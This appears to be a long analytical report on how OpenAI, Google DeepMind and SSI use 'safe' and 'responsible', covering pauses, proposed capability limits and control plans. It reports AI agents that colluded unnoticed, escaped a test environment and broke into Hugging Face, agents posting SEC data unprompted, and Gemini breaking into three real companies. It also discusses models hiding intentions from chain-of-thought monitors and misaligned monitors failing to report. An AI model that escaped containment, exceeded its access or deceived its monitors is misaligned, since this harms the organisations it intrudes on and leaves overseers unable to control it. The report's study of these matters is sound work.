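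OpenAI gave two accounts of why it acted. In the post, it listed the Hugging Face incident first among its reasons for urgency, followed by Astra's hacking ability. But it told reporters the same day that the safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". According to Forlini, the company's safety framework had already committed it to pausing development if a model reached the Critical level. So OpenAI paused in August partly in response to an accident and partly to keep an earlier promise, and it deserves some credit for the second. It was selling Astra by early September.

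Accounts differ on when and why the second pause began. AsiaOne's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026), an Associated Press story, places the decision hours after OpenAI disclosed on 25 September that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites. In one case, the agents posted public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere on the internet without being told to. OpenAI later said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access.

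If the later account is right, Altman addressed the Security Council on 23 September during a pause that OpenAI had not yet announced. "We have unilaterally slowed down in the past," he told the Council. "We will do so in the future." According to The Next Web's *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (2026), he said that no level of catastrophic risk was acceptable, whether people put it at 10% or 0.1%, and that companies should not train a model without a strong case that it would stay under human control. He named two main dangers, only one of which had been the theme of the spring essays: people might lose control of their future to AI, or AI might give a small group far too much power.

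He had taken the same position with business readers a week earlier. In Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), he called the Hugging Face break-in OpenAI's biggest single wake-up call and promised that "we will not put the world in harm's way" to get AI's benefits. The magazine summarized his position as being that safety, not business pressure, sets the pace. That claim was hard to reconcile with recent releases. Schulze and Stoddart pointed out that both OpenAI and Anthropic had released new models in the week before the UN meeting, after their leaders had called for the industry to slow down. A lab can release a model it finished earlier while it pauses work on a more dangerous one, but most people hearing the speech would not have made that distinction.

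A few days after the speech, OpenAI turned part of it into guidelines. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, said that structured safety documentation should be a condition of continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. A full safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that something is safe enough to operate, as aviation and nuclear power require. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because each new level of capability brings behaviour that nobody predicted. Altman had seemed to promise more in New York, where a strong case for human control sounded like a condition that labs could already meet.

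### The November proposal

On 30 November Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. The title resembles language about control that Microsoft AI's executives had been using for a year. Altman and Brockman said they would "rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gave up humanity's control (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*), and they asked every frontier lab to make the same commitment.

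Altman and Brockman's reasoning goes beyond OpenAI's 2023 essay, which treated safety as a technical problem that researchers had yet to solve. They wrote that even if AI were perfectly aligned, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). A system might pursue exactly the goals people have and still make decisions that nobody could check or reverse. If so, solving alignment is not enough, and labs also need to limit how far AI gets ahead of people.

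The proposal would work roughly like this:

1. The labs agree on a common measure of how capable their models are.
2. They set a threshold on that measure which none of them will cross for the time being.
3. A lab that wants to go further has to show that it has sufficient safeguards. For the first threshold, the test is whether people can still monitor what the models are doing.
4. The limit rises as safety methods improve and as people's own abilities grow.

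The measure that OpenAI suggests is perplexity, which Pachocki had put forward eight days earlier. A language model reads text in small chunks called tokens, and at each point it gives every possible next token a probability. Suppose a text has *N* tokens and the model gave the token that actually came next a probability of *p*₁ the first time, *p*₂ the second time and so on. Then

log-perplexity = −(log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*ₙ) / *N*

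with *n* equal to *N*. Perplexity is the number whose logarithm this is. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing each time among four equally likely options. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on perplexity and OpenAI's newest models score below 0.8, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (2026). Since perplexity can't be lower than 1, these must be log-perplexities. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to about 2.2. Over this seemingly small drop, the models went from fluent conversation to expert hacking and new results in mathematics.

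In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued for the measure on the grounds that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict an enormous body of text, and that the techniques labs apply afterwards mainly harness it. He acknowledged that publishing the scores would give competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's progress. Several frequent critics of the labs were pleased, including Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, who thanked the company for sharing "More than Anthropic did!"

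His remark appears in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), where Mowshowitz welcomes the data and explains why perplexity would make a poor limit on its own. Perplexity covers only pretraining, the stage at which a model learns to predict text. In OpenAI's own chart, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores even though they came out almost three years apart, because OpenAI made most of its progress in between through later training. A perplexity limit set just beyond GPT-4 in 2023 would have blocked the larger GPT-4.5 but allowed GPT-5.2.

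Perplexity scores are also hard to compare between labs, because companies divide text into tokens differently and longer tokens are harder to predict. Mowshowitz suggests that each lab could start by publishing the trend within its own family of models. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of AI development, wrote that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score, so a lab that limited perplexity would not know which dangers it was avoiding. Pachocki wants limits that use "other measurements" as well as perplexity.

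Altman and Brockman want to limit superintelligence relative to humans, but perplexity compares models with one another. Someone would also have to work out what perplexity score corresponds to a given lead over humans, and how to tell when people have caught up.

The monitoring test also has a weakness, because labs now rely heavily on reading a model's chain of thought, the text it produces while working through a problem. Forlini notes that researchers, including some at Anthropic, have found that this text does not always reflect what the model is doing. Pachocki told reporters that OpenAI had designed its training to make models less likely to learn to hide their intentions in this text. The Next Web reports that he wants limits to stay in place until labs understand their models better and have a successor to chain-of-thought monitors. But the proposal doesn't specify how good monitoring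 must be to pass.

OpenAI also left out where the first limit should sit, who would check that labs obeyed it and what would happen to one that did not, as Constantin points out. *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026), a short commentary on the post, calls it "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". This is too strong, because limits that rise over time can still slow a lab down if someone other than the lab decides whether it has earned the next step. Without such a judge, Downes is close to right, because each lab would be assessing itself. OpenAI's latest proposal defines its measure better than its 2023 proposal did, but it is vaguer about enforcement, for which the earlier one had at least named an inspectorate.

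### Why ask for shared rules?

OpenAI's main argument for common limits is that they would stop careful labs from falling behind. Suppose two labs are equally advanced, and one pauses for six months to fix its safeguards. The other keeps going, wins the customers and staff, and soon decides how the most powerful models work. The careful lab has made itself weaker without making the world much safer. Knowing this, it will pause less often than it thinks wise. If both have to stop at the same threshold, neither loses ground. Altman and Brockman offered their own September pause as an example, saying it came "at a real competitive cost".

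The argument is sound only if nearly every strong lab takes part and there is some way to catch cheating, and neither condition has been met yet. President Trump said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", although Altman has pointed to the White House Accords, under which he says labs agreed to establish safety standards. Shared rules could also protect today's leading labs from newcomers, a worry Altman acknowledged at the UN when he said that standards should not lock in incumbents.

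The argument also gives no reason for OpenAI to wait. At Salesforce's Dreamforce conference, Altman said that no company should let its safety depend on what its rivals do. At the UN, he denied that competition made it impossible to slow down. In August he wrote on X that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime", as Zahn and O'Callaghan reported. By his own account, OpenAI could adopt a limit for itself today and invite the others to follow.

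### Two readings of the turn

One explanation of the change after July is that OpenAI learned from new events. Its supporters can point out that a group of agents had cooperated for months without anyone noticing and then escaped from an environment that OpenAI had thought secure. The danger was known in theory, and OpenAI had written about it in 2023, but it now had evidence that its own defences did not work. Astra's hacking ability was a separate discovery in early August. The new message also fits what happened, since OpenAI did lose control of the agents.

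The rest of this case depends on what OpenAI gave up by delaying its largest training run, accepting a heavy monitoring burden and showing rivals its scores. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, gives a reason to discount some of this. In September OpenAI was so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. A company with such a shortage loses less by pausing training, because it can use the capacity elsewhere, but the shortage also makes a 20% monitoring overhead harder to bear.

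The other explanation is that OpenAI needed to limit the damage. Employees had resigned, former researchers' warnings had gone viral, and lawmakers were pressing the labs to slow down. On 16 November California sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). Pachocki's essay came out six days later and the proposal for shared limits eight days after that. The lawsuit gave OpenAI an interest in showing that it had paused and in presenting the danger as a problem for the whole industry.

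The lawsuit can't have caused the turn, because OpenAI announced its first pause three months earlier. The company could have foreseen legal trouble from July onward, but some of what it said seems unhelpful to a defendant. It admitted gaps in its monitoring, and Altman told the UN that labs should not train models without a strong case for human control, a standard that a plaintiff could hold OpenAI to.

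The strongest evidence for the second explanation is that the November proposal binds OpenAI very little, since it contains no number, inspector or penalty. The pauses favour the first, especially if the September one really began before the public knew about it. Both motives were probably present, and OpenAI's future conduct should show which is stronger.

| What to watch | If OpenAI mainly learned something | If it mainly needed to limit the damage |
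| --- | --- | --- |
| The first limit | It adopts one that delays its own next model | It waits for rivals, or picks one that its next model can meet |
| Later pauses | They also happen when no scandal is in the news | They follow bad publicity |
| Outside checks | Inspectors can publish unfavourable findings | OpenAI judges its own safeguards |
| Legislation | It supports laws that would enforce the limits | It prefers voluntary standards |
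| After California's lawsuit | The message stays the same | The message softens |

Court proceedings may help sooner. If OpenAI has to hand over internal messages in the case, they could show whether its researchers were asking for pauses and limits before its lawyers and publicists took an interest.

OpenAI could also settle much of the question on its own. Its published scores include those of an unreleased model that is already well ahead of GPT-6.2, its best public model. A first limit set between the two models' scores would apply to OpenAI immediately.

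## "Responsible" at Google DeepMind

OpenAI has changed how it describes the dangers of AI several times since 2023, while Google has kept using the word "responsible", usually paired with "bold". Google DeepMind describes its work as building AI "safely and responsibly". Google uses "responsible" to cover much more than preventing disasters, including launching useful products, so it is hard to say what would break its promise to be responsible.

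### "Bold and responsible"

Five executives signed Google's *Why we focus on AI (and to what end)* in 2023, including the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind. They wrote that Google wanted to develop AI "boldly and responsibly", and they listed nine kinds of risk, including that AI might fail to work as intended, be released too early, spread false information, reinforce discrimination, weaken cybersecurity or increase inequality through its effect on jobs. The list doesn't include people losing control of AI, although OpenAI's leaders were warning of existential risk that same year. The executives also said they aimed to "help shape" innovation that benefits society without slowing it down.

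Google's *AI Principles*, which the company rewrote in February 2025, gives the fullest definition of "bold" and "responsible". Being bold means "rapidly innovating and deploying AI in groundbreaking products". Being responsible means building AI that "addresses both user needs and broader responsibilities" while protecting users' safety, security and privacy. The second definition is partly circular because it uses "responsibilities" to define responsibility.

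Google then sets out three principles. Under "bold innovation" it promises to advance research and to release AI where the likely benefits "substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks". Under "responsible development and deployment" it promises appropriate human oversight, safety research, rigorous testing, protection of privacy and intellectual property, and efforts to avoid unfair bias. "Collaborative progress, together" means giving others tools and working with researchers, governments and civil society. Oddly, Google puts its main test for harm under boldness, which makes weighing the dangers part of the case for going ahead.

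By February 2026, the meaning had broadened further. Laurie Richardson, who heads trust and safety at Google, wrote in the foreword to the company's *Progress Report* (2026) that responsibility "is not only about stopping bad outcomes" but also about giving people broad access to AI. The report presents flood forecasts and a program that screens for diabetic eye disease alongside accounts of safety testing. Google's *Our approach to making AI helpful for everyone*, a web page for policymakers, describes responsibility as both reducing risks and improving lives.

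There is a good argument for including benefits in the definition of responsibility. The eye-disease program has supported nearly a million screenings, and withholding it out of caution would have left some people to go blind. But the broad definition also lets Google call almost any decision responsible, because it can justify releasing a product by its benefits and holding one back as caution.

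### How "responsible" differs from "safe"

"Safe" describes what a system will do, whereas "responsible" describes how a company behaves. A lab could test a model thoroughly and the model could still go wrong after release. An accident is strong evidence against a claim that a model was safe, but a lab can always reply that it acted responsibly and was unlucky.

The two claims also need different evidence. An outsider could check whether a model is safe by testing it, but to check whether Google is responsible, they would need to know who reviewed the model, what they found and whether they had the power to stop its release. Google describes its procedures in some detail. A Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind approves model releases, and other groups review applications. An AGI Futures Council, made up of senior managers and directors of Google's parent company, Alphabet, advises on long-term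 risks. Google does not report how often any of these groups has delayed or rejected a launch, which would be the most useful thing to know about them.

"Responsible" also covers a wider range of issues. Google's 2026 report includes both content safety, such as child safety, sexual content, mental health and watermarks for AI-generated images, and catastrophic safety, such as cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear risks. Helen King, who heads responsibility at Google DeepMind, co-announced it in *Our 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report* (Richardson and King, 2026). Google's Content Adversarial Red Team ran more than 350 exercises in 2025 to try to make the company's products misbehave, but these provide little evidence about whether people could keep control of a much more capable model.

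The most testable part of the promise is the Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind's published rules on which safeguards a more capable model requires. It sets "Critical Capability Levels", thresholds beyond which a model could cause severe harm without added protections. If Google released a model past one of these levels without the protections, critics could point to the rule it had broken. Google published a report on how it tested Gemini 3 against the thresholds, and it let outside evaluators and Britain's AI Security Institute examine the model.

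A promise about conduct has the advantage that a company can keep it, while no lab can guarantee that its model will never do harm. Courts also judge negligence by conduct, asking whether someone took reasonable care. But a court applies an outside standard, whereas Google mostly decides for itself what counts as "appropriate" oversight.

### The research behind the word

Google DeepMind's most detailed account of catastrophic danger is *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a 145-page paper from April 2025 by Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025). Dragan, Shah and colleagues (2025), all four of whom co-wrote the paper, introduced it to a wider audience the same day, but their title, *Taking a responsible path to AGI*, used "responsible" instead of "safety". A day later, Google (2025) told readers of its company blog about a new paper on "responsible" AGI.

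Shah and colleagues focus on severe harm, meaning incidents serious enough to "significantly harm humanity". They consider AI that matches the top 1% of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks, and they find it plausible that such systems will exist by 2030. They sort the risks by who or what is at fault, because that determines the remedy.

| Risk area | What goes wrong | Example | Does the plan cover it? |
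| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misuse | A user deliberately gets the AI to cause harm | A hacker uses it to attack critical infrastructure | Yes |
| Misalignment | The AI knowingly acts against its developer's intent | It gives convincing answers that it knows are wrong | Yes |
| Mistakes | The AI causes harm without realising | It overloads a power line that needed maintenance | No, because ordinary safety engineering should make severe harm unlikely |
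| Structural risks | Many people, organisations and AI systems interact badly, with no single one at fault | People gradually lose influence to AI systems | No, because these risks need new norms and institutions |

The plan for preventing misuse is to test whether a model has a dangerous ability and, if it does, to keep bad actors from using it. Developers can train the model to refuse harmful requests, watch for suspicious ones, limit access to approved users and protect the model from theft. A separate team then tries to get around these measures.

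Misalignment is harder, and the plan has two lines of defence. The first is to train a model with the right goals. Training depends on someone telling good answers from bad ones, which people may be unable to do once a model knows more than they do. Shah and colleagues therefore want AI to help with the judging. In one version, two copies of a model each try to show a human judge the flaws in the other's answers, including subtle mistakes the other is hiding. Developers use the resulting judgments to train the model, and look for unusual situations in which it still behaves badly.

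The second line of defence is for when that training has failed. Developers treat the model like an employee who might be a saboteur. They restrict what it can reach, run it in closed environments and record its actions. A monitoring program that uses little computing power checks everything the model does and passes the most suspicious cases to a more capable one. The monitors are also AI systems, so they too might be misaligned and deliberately fail to report a problem. Shah and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and call their approach "a roadmap rather than a solution".

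For most risks they favour "observe and mitigate", which means releasing a technology in stages, watching for problems and tightening safeguards in response. They call this "insufficient" for severe harm, because it would mean waiting for a catastrophe in order to learn from it. But precautions taken early, on little evidence, may turn out to be useless or harmful. As a compromise, they propose to prepare now for dangers that could arise from foreseeable abilities and to leave more speculative ones, including those specific to superintelligence, until there is more evidence.

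This compromise works only if the evidence arrives in time. Shah and colleagues expect it to, because they think AI improves fairly smoothly as developers add computing power and research effort. But they also think it plausible that AI will speed up AI research, in which case many small improvements could come in a very short time. They argue that AI would speed up safety research too, but admit that nobody can predict whether it will do so as much. They expect their methods to let people supervise a moderately more capable system, but probably not a superintelligence. A similar worry led Altman and Brockman to propose shared limits in November 2026.

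The paper doesn't commit Google to stopping at that point. Shah and colleagues describe a research agenda and say governance matters at least as much as the technical work, partly because an attacker can always switch to a less careful lab's model. Shane Legg, a co-author and DeepMind's chief AGI scientist, said the technology "can and should be regulated", according to Axios' *It's time to start preparing for AGI, Google says*.

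### The pledge on weapons and surveillance

In its first AI Principles, published in 2018, Google made a promise that was much easier to break, listing four kinds of application it would not pursue. These were weapons, surveillance that violates "internationally accepted norms", technologies likely to cause overall harm, and technologies whose purpose conflicts with international law and human rights. Google called the principles "concrete standards" that would affect its business decisions.

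Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice president, announced the new version on 4 February 2025 in Google's *Responsible AI*. It no longer included the list. They explained that AI had become a general-purpose technology, that governments and standards bodies had since published frameworks of their own, and that there was "a global competition taking place for AI leadership". They wrote that democracies should lead in AI and work with companies on AI that supports national security. Their post does not mention weapons or surveillance, so readers had to compare the two versions to see what had changed. Journalists did so at once, for example in the Jersey Evening Post's *Google drops pledge on not using AI for weapons* (2025).

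In 2018 Google already weighed benefits against risks, but its principles ruled out weapons regardless of the benefits, so it would have had to refuse an army that asked for software to pick missile targets. Under the present principles, Google would itself judge whether the benefits substantially outweigh the risks, arrange "appropriate" human oversight and check that the project respects widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Building a system for a plainly illegal purpose would still break these principles, but many weapons are legal.

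Google can argue that dropping the list did not break a promise, because in 2018 it announced its "willingness to adapt" as it learned. The old list also allowed some military work, including cybersecurity, training and search and rescue, and changing a public rule is more honest than quietly violating it. But the list was valuable because it told people what Google would turn down even when the work was attractive, and a commitment does little to constrain a company that can withdraw it once it becomes inconvenient.

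*Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that Google announced a classified AI contract with the Pentagon in April 2026. Alex Turner, a core contributor to the safety paper, had fought the deal from inside the company and later left. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner reports that Hassabis insisted Google's AI principles "haven't changed". That could be true of the 2025 wording, but the 2018 wording had certainly changed.

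### Brin, Hassabis and the race

In May 2025, a month after the safety paper came out, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin appeared beside Hassabis at the company's annual developer conference. "We fully intend that Gemini will be the very first AGI," he said. VentureBeat described this as the first time a Google executive had explicitly said the company intended to win the race to AGI. Hassabis called the current excitement about AGI "overblown" and thought that reaching it might take one or two more breakthroughs. Asked whether AGI would come before or after 2030, Brin said before and Hassabis said just after.

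Hassabis was mostly objecting to loose use of the term AGI, which he would reserve for a system that could do everything the best human minds have done, including the work of Einstein and Mozart. Shah and colleagues use a less demanding definition in their paper. Someone with a stricter definition will naturally expect AGI later, and Hassabis did not suggest that Google should slow down. VentureBeat treated the exchange as a contest between speed and restraint, which makes him sound more cautious about danger than he was.

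The difference in tone still matters because Shah and colleagues had just warned that competitive pressure could lead to a "race to the bottom on safety", and Brin was announcing that Google meant to win the competition. Three months earlier, Pichai had told an international AI summit in Paris that "the biggest risk could be missing out". Legg, by contrast, told Axios that safety had become "a bad word in a certain political sphere" and that the enthusiasm should not overshadow it.

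These remarks are all consistent with the promise to be bold and responsible, since Brin and Pichai were being bold and Legg was being responsible. The two goals would visibly conflict only if Google had to choose between them, for example between fixing a flaw and beating OpenAI to a release. The AI Principles include no rule for which should take priority. Google could settle this by stating how much delay it would accept for safety when a rival is ahead.

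### Gemini inside three companies

A security exercise in May 2026 tested the promise more directly. Irregular, an outside security firm, had asked Gemini to retrieve information from a fictional company's software. The firm had not meant to give the model internet access, but a connection was open, and the fictional company had the same name as a real one. Gemini broke into three real companies' systems. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Gemini guessed passwords until one worked in one case and found login details in a public repository in the other two. It stopped when it realised that the companies were real. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) adds that Gemini reportedly took no information, and attributes the episode to human error.

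By the safety paper's definitions, this looks like a mistake rather than misalignment, because the model apparently did not know it was attacking real targets. Shah and colleagues had left mistakes out of their plan because ordinary testing and engineering should handle them. Here the ordinary engineering failed, and so did the closed environment, one of the measures in their second line of defence. The harm was far from severe, so the incident doesn't refute their reasoning, but it does show how easily a basic precaution can fail.

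Three months before the test, Google had described a simulated environment for testing its agents "without exposing the public web to potential harm". The statement was not false, because it described Google's own facility and not Irregular's. But a customer who read it would reasonably have expected the same protection when Google's contractors did the testing. A source told Sabin that the labs and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards.

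Google's silence afterwards is harder to defend than the accident. Irregular says it notified the labs in late July. OpenAI had just published its account of the Hugging Face break-in, and Anthropic and Meta disclosed their own incidents that summer. Google confirmed the Gemini intrusions only on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal reported them. TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) accuses Google in its headline of keeping the matter quiet "for months". If Google first learned of it from Irregular's notice, the delay was about seven weeks, shorter than the headline implies but long enough to tell the public. Heather Adkins, a Google security executive, said her team had contacted the affected companies and worked with Irregular on changes to its testing.

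Google's promise that comes closest to covering this is the commitment in its AI Principles to "sharing our learnings with the ecosystem." Other labs used the same evaluator and had the same problem, so prompt publication would have helped them and anyone else running such tests. But Google set no deadline and did not define "learnings", so it could call a disclosure consistent with its principles even if it came seven weeks late or a newspaper had forced it. Some cybersecurity laws require companies to report an intrusion within a fixed number of days, and a similar rule would have made it clear whether Google had complied.

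### Who the word is for

Google's choice of where to publish its statements suggests that regulators are the main audience. Google organized its *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025) around four tasks from a framework by the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST): governing, mapping, measuring and managing risk. It also gave a 28-page response to an OECD questionnaire about how it identifies and evaluates AI risks. Officials are used to checking whether a company has procedures and follows them, so "responsible" suits them better than a prediction about what a model will do. The word also suits Google, which tells policymakers that it supports "a pro-innovation policy agenda". A lab that points to its good procedures is implicitly arguing for rules about procedures and against limits on what it may build.

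Business customers also care about some of these documents. Manyika and Hassabis wrote that organisations and governments increasingly look to common standards when deciding how to use AI. Google's 2026 report gives much space to its Secure AI Framework, which includes guidance for other firms on protecting AI agents from attack. A bank choosing a supplier can use this material in its own risk assessment.

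Few ordinary users will read a 16-page progress report, but they can see Google's approach to responsibility in its products' settings and warnings. The Gemini agent in the Chrome browser has to ask before it buys something or posts on social media, and people can choose whether Gemini can use their personal data. These protections are modest, but users can check whether they work.

The evidence about shareholders is more indirect. When Google went public in 2004, its founders wrote in a letter that they would take a long-term view even at some short-term cost, and Google cited that letter in its 2018 principles. In 2023 its executives wrote that AI should generate "sustaining value" to pay for further investment. Shareholders in a large, profitable company like Google might fear that it will fall behind newer rivals, or that a scandal will damage its existing business. The adjectives "bold"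 and "responsible" fit those two fears.

That existing business also helps explain why Google sounds calmer than its rivals. Anthropic and OpenAI have had to explain why they are building something they say could be catastrophic. In 2023 Google's executives presented AI as the next step in the company's much older mission to organise the world's information, and illustrated it with Search, Maps and Photos. Billions of people already used Google's products, and a warning about human extinction would have given them a reason to worry about a company they had trusted for years.

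## "Safe" as a company name: Safe Superintelligence Inc.

The "safe" in Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) describes a single product that doesn't exist yet, while Google uses "responsible" for almost everything it does for its billions of users. By October 2026, 28 months after its founding, SSI had released nothing. Outsiders can judge the name only by a short founding statement, a few interviews with Ilya Sutskever and how the company has used its money.

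### One goal, one product

A month after leaving OpenAI, Sutskever announced SSI on 19 June 2024 with Daniel Levy, a former OpenAI colleague, and Daniel Gross, who had worked on AI at Apple. Sutskever had joined the directors who dismissed Altman in November 2023, but within days he said he regretted it. Hetzner (2024), in *Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI after mutinying against Sam Altman*, reported the launch alongside Jan Leike's accusation that OpenAI had broken a promise to give his and Sutskever's safety team 20% of its computing power. The new company's name therefore sounded to some like a comment on OpenAI. In Constellation Research's *Safe Superintelligence Inc. launches*, an analyst repeated a joke that compared SSI to Coca-Cola Classic and called it "OpenAI Original".

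In its founding statement, Safe Superintelligence calls itself the world's first "straight-shot SSI lab", meaning it intends to build superintelligence without selling weaker systems along the way. It describes SSI as "our mission, our name, and our entire product roadmap". The founders promised their business model would keep safety, security and progress "insulated from short-term commercial pressures".

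"One product" is the most testable of these phrases, because SSI would clearly break its promise by selling an ordinary chatbot. "Short-term" is much looser, because the founders promised only that they wouldn't need profit soon, not that they would give it up. Hetzner pointed out that they had not explained how SSI would pay its bills or earn a return for its investors, or whether it would cap that return as OpenAI did at the time.

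### "Safe like nuclear safety"

Sutskever said he meant "safe like nuclear safety as opposed to safe as in 'trust and safety'", according to GZERO Media's *What is “safe” superintelligence?* Content moderators, who do trust and safety work, make many mistakes but can correct most of them after a complaint. Nuclear accidents are rare but nobody can undo them, so engineers have to do most of their safety work before they switch the reactor on. If superintelligence is more like a reactor than a social network, it makes sense for a lab to release nothing until it is ready.

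GZERO Media objected that a system could meet this standard and still be racially biased, invent answers or deceive its users, and asked for better safeguards than "Keep the AI away from our nukes!" The joke misreads Sutskever, who was comparing standards of care, not talking about weapons. The complaint about bias and invented answers is fair, because his definition deliberately excludes them. But deception doesn't belong on the list. A nuclear standard of safety should rule it out, because an AI deceiving the people supervising it is one of the main ways they could lose control.

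The comparison is also a problem for SSI because nuclear operators are subject to outside oversight. They need licences, undergo inspections by regulators, and report faults so that other operators can learn from them. Sutskever had supported similar oversight for AI when he co-signed OpenAI's 2023 proposal for an international inspectorate, but SSI's founders did not mention licences, inspections or reporting requirements.

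### The case for a lab without products

The reasoning behind the founding statement goes roughly like this:

1. Product cycles push labs to cut corners on safety.
2. A lab that sells nothing escapes that push.
3. Safety and capability are both technical problems, and one team can solve them together.
4. Such a lab can therefore advance "as fast as possible" while its safety "always remains ahead".

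Sutskever expanded on the danger of product cycles in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He said that companies in the market have to join a "rat race" full of difficult trade-offs. Leike had made the same complaint when he left OpenAI. But a lab can have a serious accident without launching a product. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, and SSI will also have to test powerful models in private.

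Patel also objected that he couldn't think of any engineering field that had made its products safer mostly by thinking about safety. Airliners crash less often now, and bugs in Linux are harder to find, largely because people used these things, noticed failures and fixed them. Sutskever's nuclear comparison partly answers this, since nobody wants to learn from meltdowns. But reactor operators also learn from small faults and near misses in reactors that are already running.

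The claim that a lab without products escapes commercial pressure is weaker. A company without revenue has to go back to investors whenever it needs more money, while one with profitable products can turn them away. The founders wrote that their investors were "aligned" with the goal, but they have not published the terms. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Second Interview With Ilya Sutskever* repeats the columnist Matt Levine's joke that an AI company full of talented researchers makes money because people give it money, and adds that investors can't judge a company by its revenue if it has none. Having no revenue to be judged on protects SSI only as long as its investors are patient. A lab that wants to reach superintelligence first also has a reason to hurry, even if it has no customers.

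Sutskever gave the best argument for working on safety and capability together when he told Patel that today's models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best. A second student, he said, practises for only 100 hours, also does very well, and will probably have the better career. Like the first student, current models have trained on a huge number of problems, but they cope badly with unfamiliar ones.

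The same weakness makes alignment difficult. Developers can teach a model to behave well in the situations they think of, but can only hope that it behaves well in others. Sutskever suggested that a model's fragile grasp of human values might be another case of unreliable generalisation. If so, a method that let models learn as people do would improve both their skills and their conduct.

He said it was still impossible to answer what would happen if models generalised much better. One reason for doubt is that a system that generalises well could apply the wrong goals consistently, much as a quick learner can become a competent criminal. Nobody outside the company can assess his method either. He said he had opinions about how to do it but that "not all machine learning ideas are discussed freely".

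In the same interview he said that "the whole problem is the power" of future AI. He thought it would help to cap the power of the most powerful superintelligence, perhaps by agreement, though he wasn't sure how. Engineers can't set such a cap alone, so by his own account safety is not purely a technical problem.

SSI has not said how it would measure its promise that safety "always remains ahead", and it has published nothing comparable to Google DeepMind's capability thresholds. 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了* (2026), a Chinese report from August, noted that SSI had published no research and that its website had long contained little besides the mission statement and a recruiting page. If safety research stalled, SSI would have to slow its capability work to keep the promise, and would no longer be advancing "as fast as possible". The founders did not acknowledge that they might have to choose between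 the two.

SSI may also make the race worse by entering it. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI over safety too, and Anthropic became one of OpenAI's strongest rivals. Sutskever told Patel that if a lab succeeded with a new approach, competitors would not know how it worked, but they would know that "something different is possible" and try to work it out. SSI could therefore speed up other labs without publishing anything about its method. So far the effect has probably been small, because SSI has shown its rivals almost nothing to react to.

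### Money, Meta and Daniel Gross

Investors have been willing to pay a great deal for a company with nothing to sell.

| When | Amount raised | Valuation | How firm the figures are |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| September 2024 | $1 billion | $5 billion | SSI announced the round |
| 2025 | $2 billion | $32 billion | Press reports; Sutskever later mentioned the valuation |
| July 2026 | About $5 billion, from Nvidia | Not public | Press reports; neither company gave a sum |

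The first two rounds add up to the $3 billion total that Sutskever gave Patel in November 2025. Later totals are less reliable. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) gives a total of more than $7 billion, citing the data company PitchBook. 智东西's *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注* (2026), another Chinese report, treats the $7 billion as money SSI had raised before the Nvidia deal, which would mean SSI raised about $4 billion without an announcement. FutureSearch, which publishes forecasts about AI companies, warns that online profiles of SSI contradict each other and that one gives an invented total of $14.1 billion.

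The valuation rose more than sixfold between the first two rounds. Investors put in $2 billion more without getting a product, which partly supports the founders' claim to be insulated from commercial pressure. But anyone who bought shares at the $32 billion valuation profits only if SSI becomes worth more than that, so a higher price raises the amount SSI must eventually earn, or persuade someone else that it will earn. When Patel asked how SSI would make money, Sutskever replied that it was focusing on research and that the answer would "reveal itself".

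In 2025, while SSI was raising money at the $32 billion valuation, Meta offered to buy the company, and Sutskever refused. Gross, his co-founder and SSI's chief executive, left for Meta. Sutskever then became chief executive, with Levy as president. Sutskever told Patel that Gross had "in some sense said yes" to the offer, had gained a lot of "near-term liquidity" by doing so, and was the only person from SSI to join Meta.

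The refusal is the best evidence that SSI meant what it said about commercial pressure, because a sale to a company that makes consumer products would almost certainly have ended the plan. It isn't conclusive, since a founder who cared nothing about safety but expected SSI to be worth far more later would also have refused. The three founders had claimed that the whole team was "aligned" with the goal, and the departure of one of them, Gross, within about a year counts slightly against that claim.

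### Second thoughts about the straight shot

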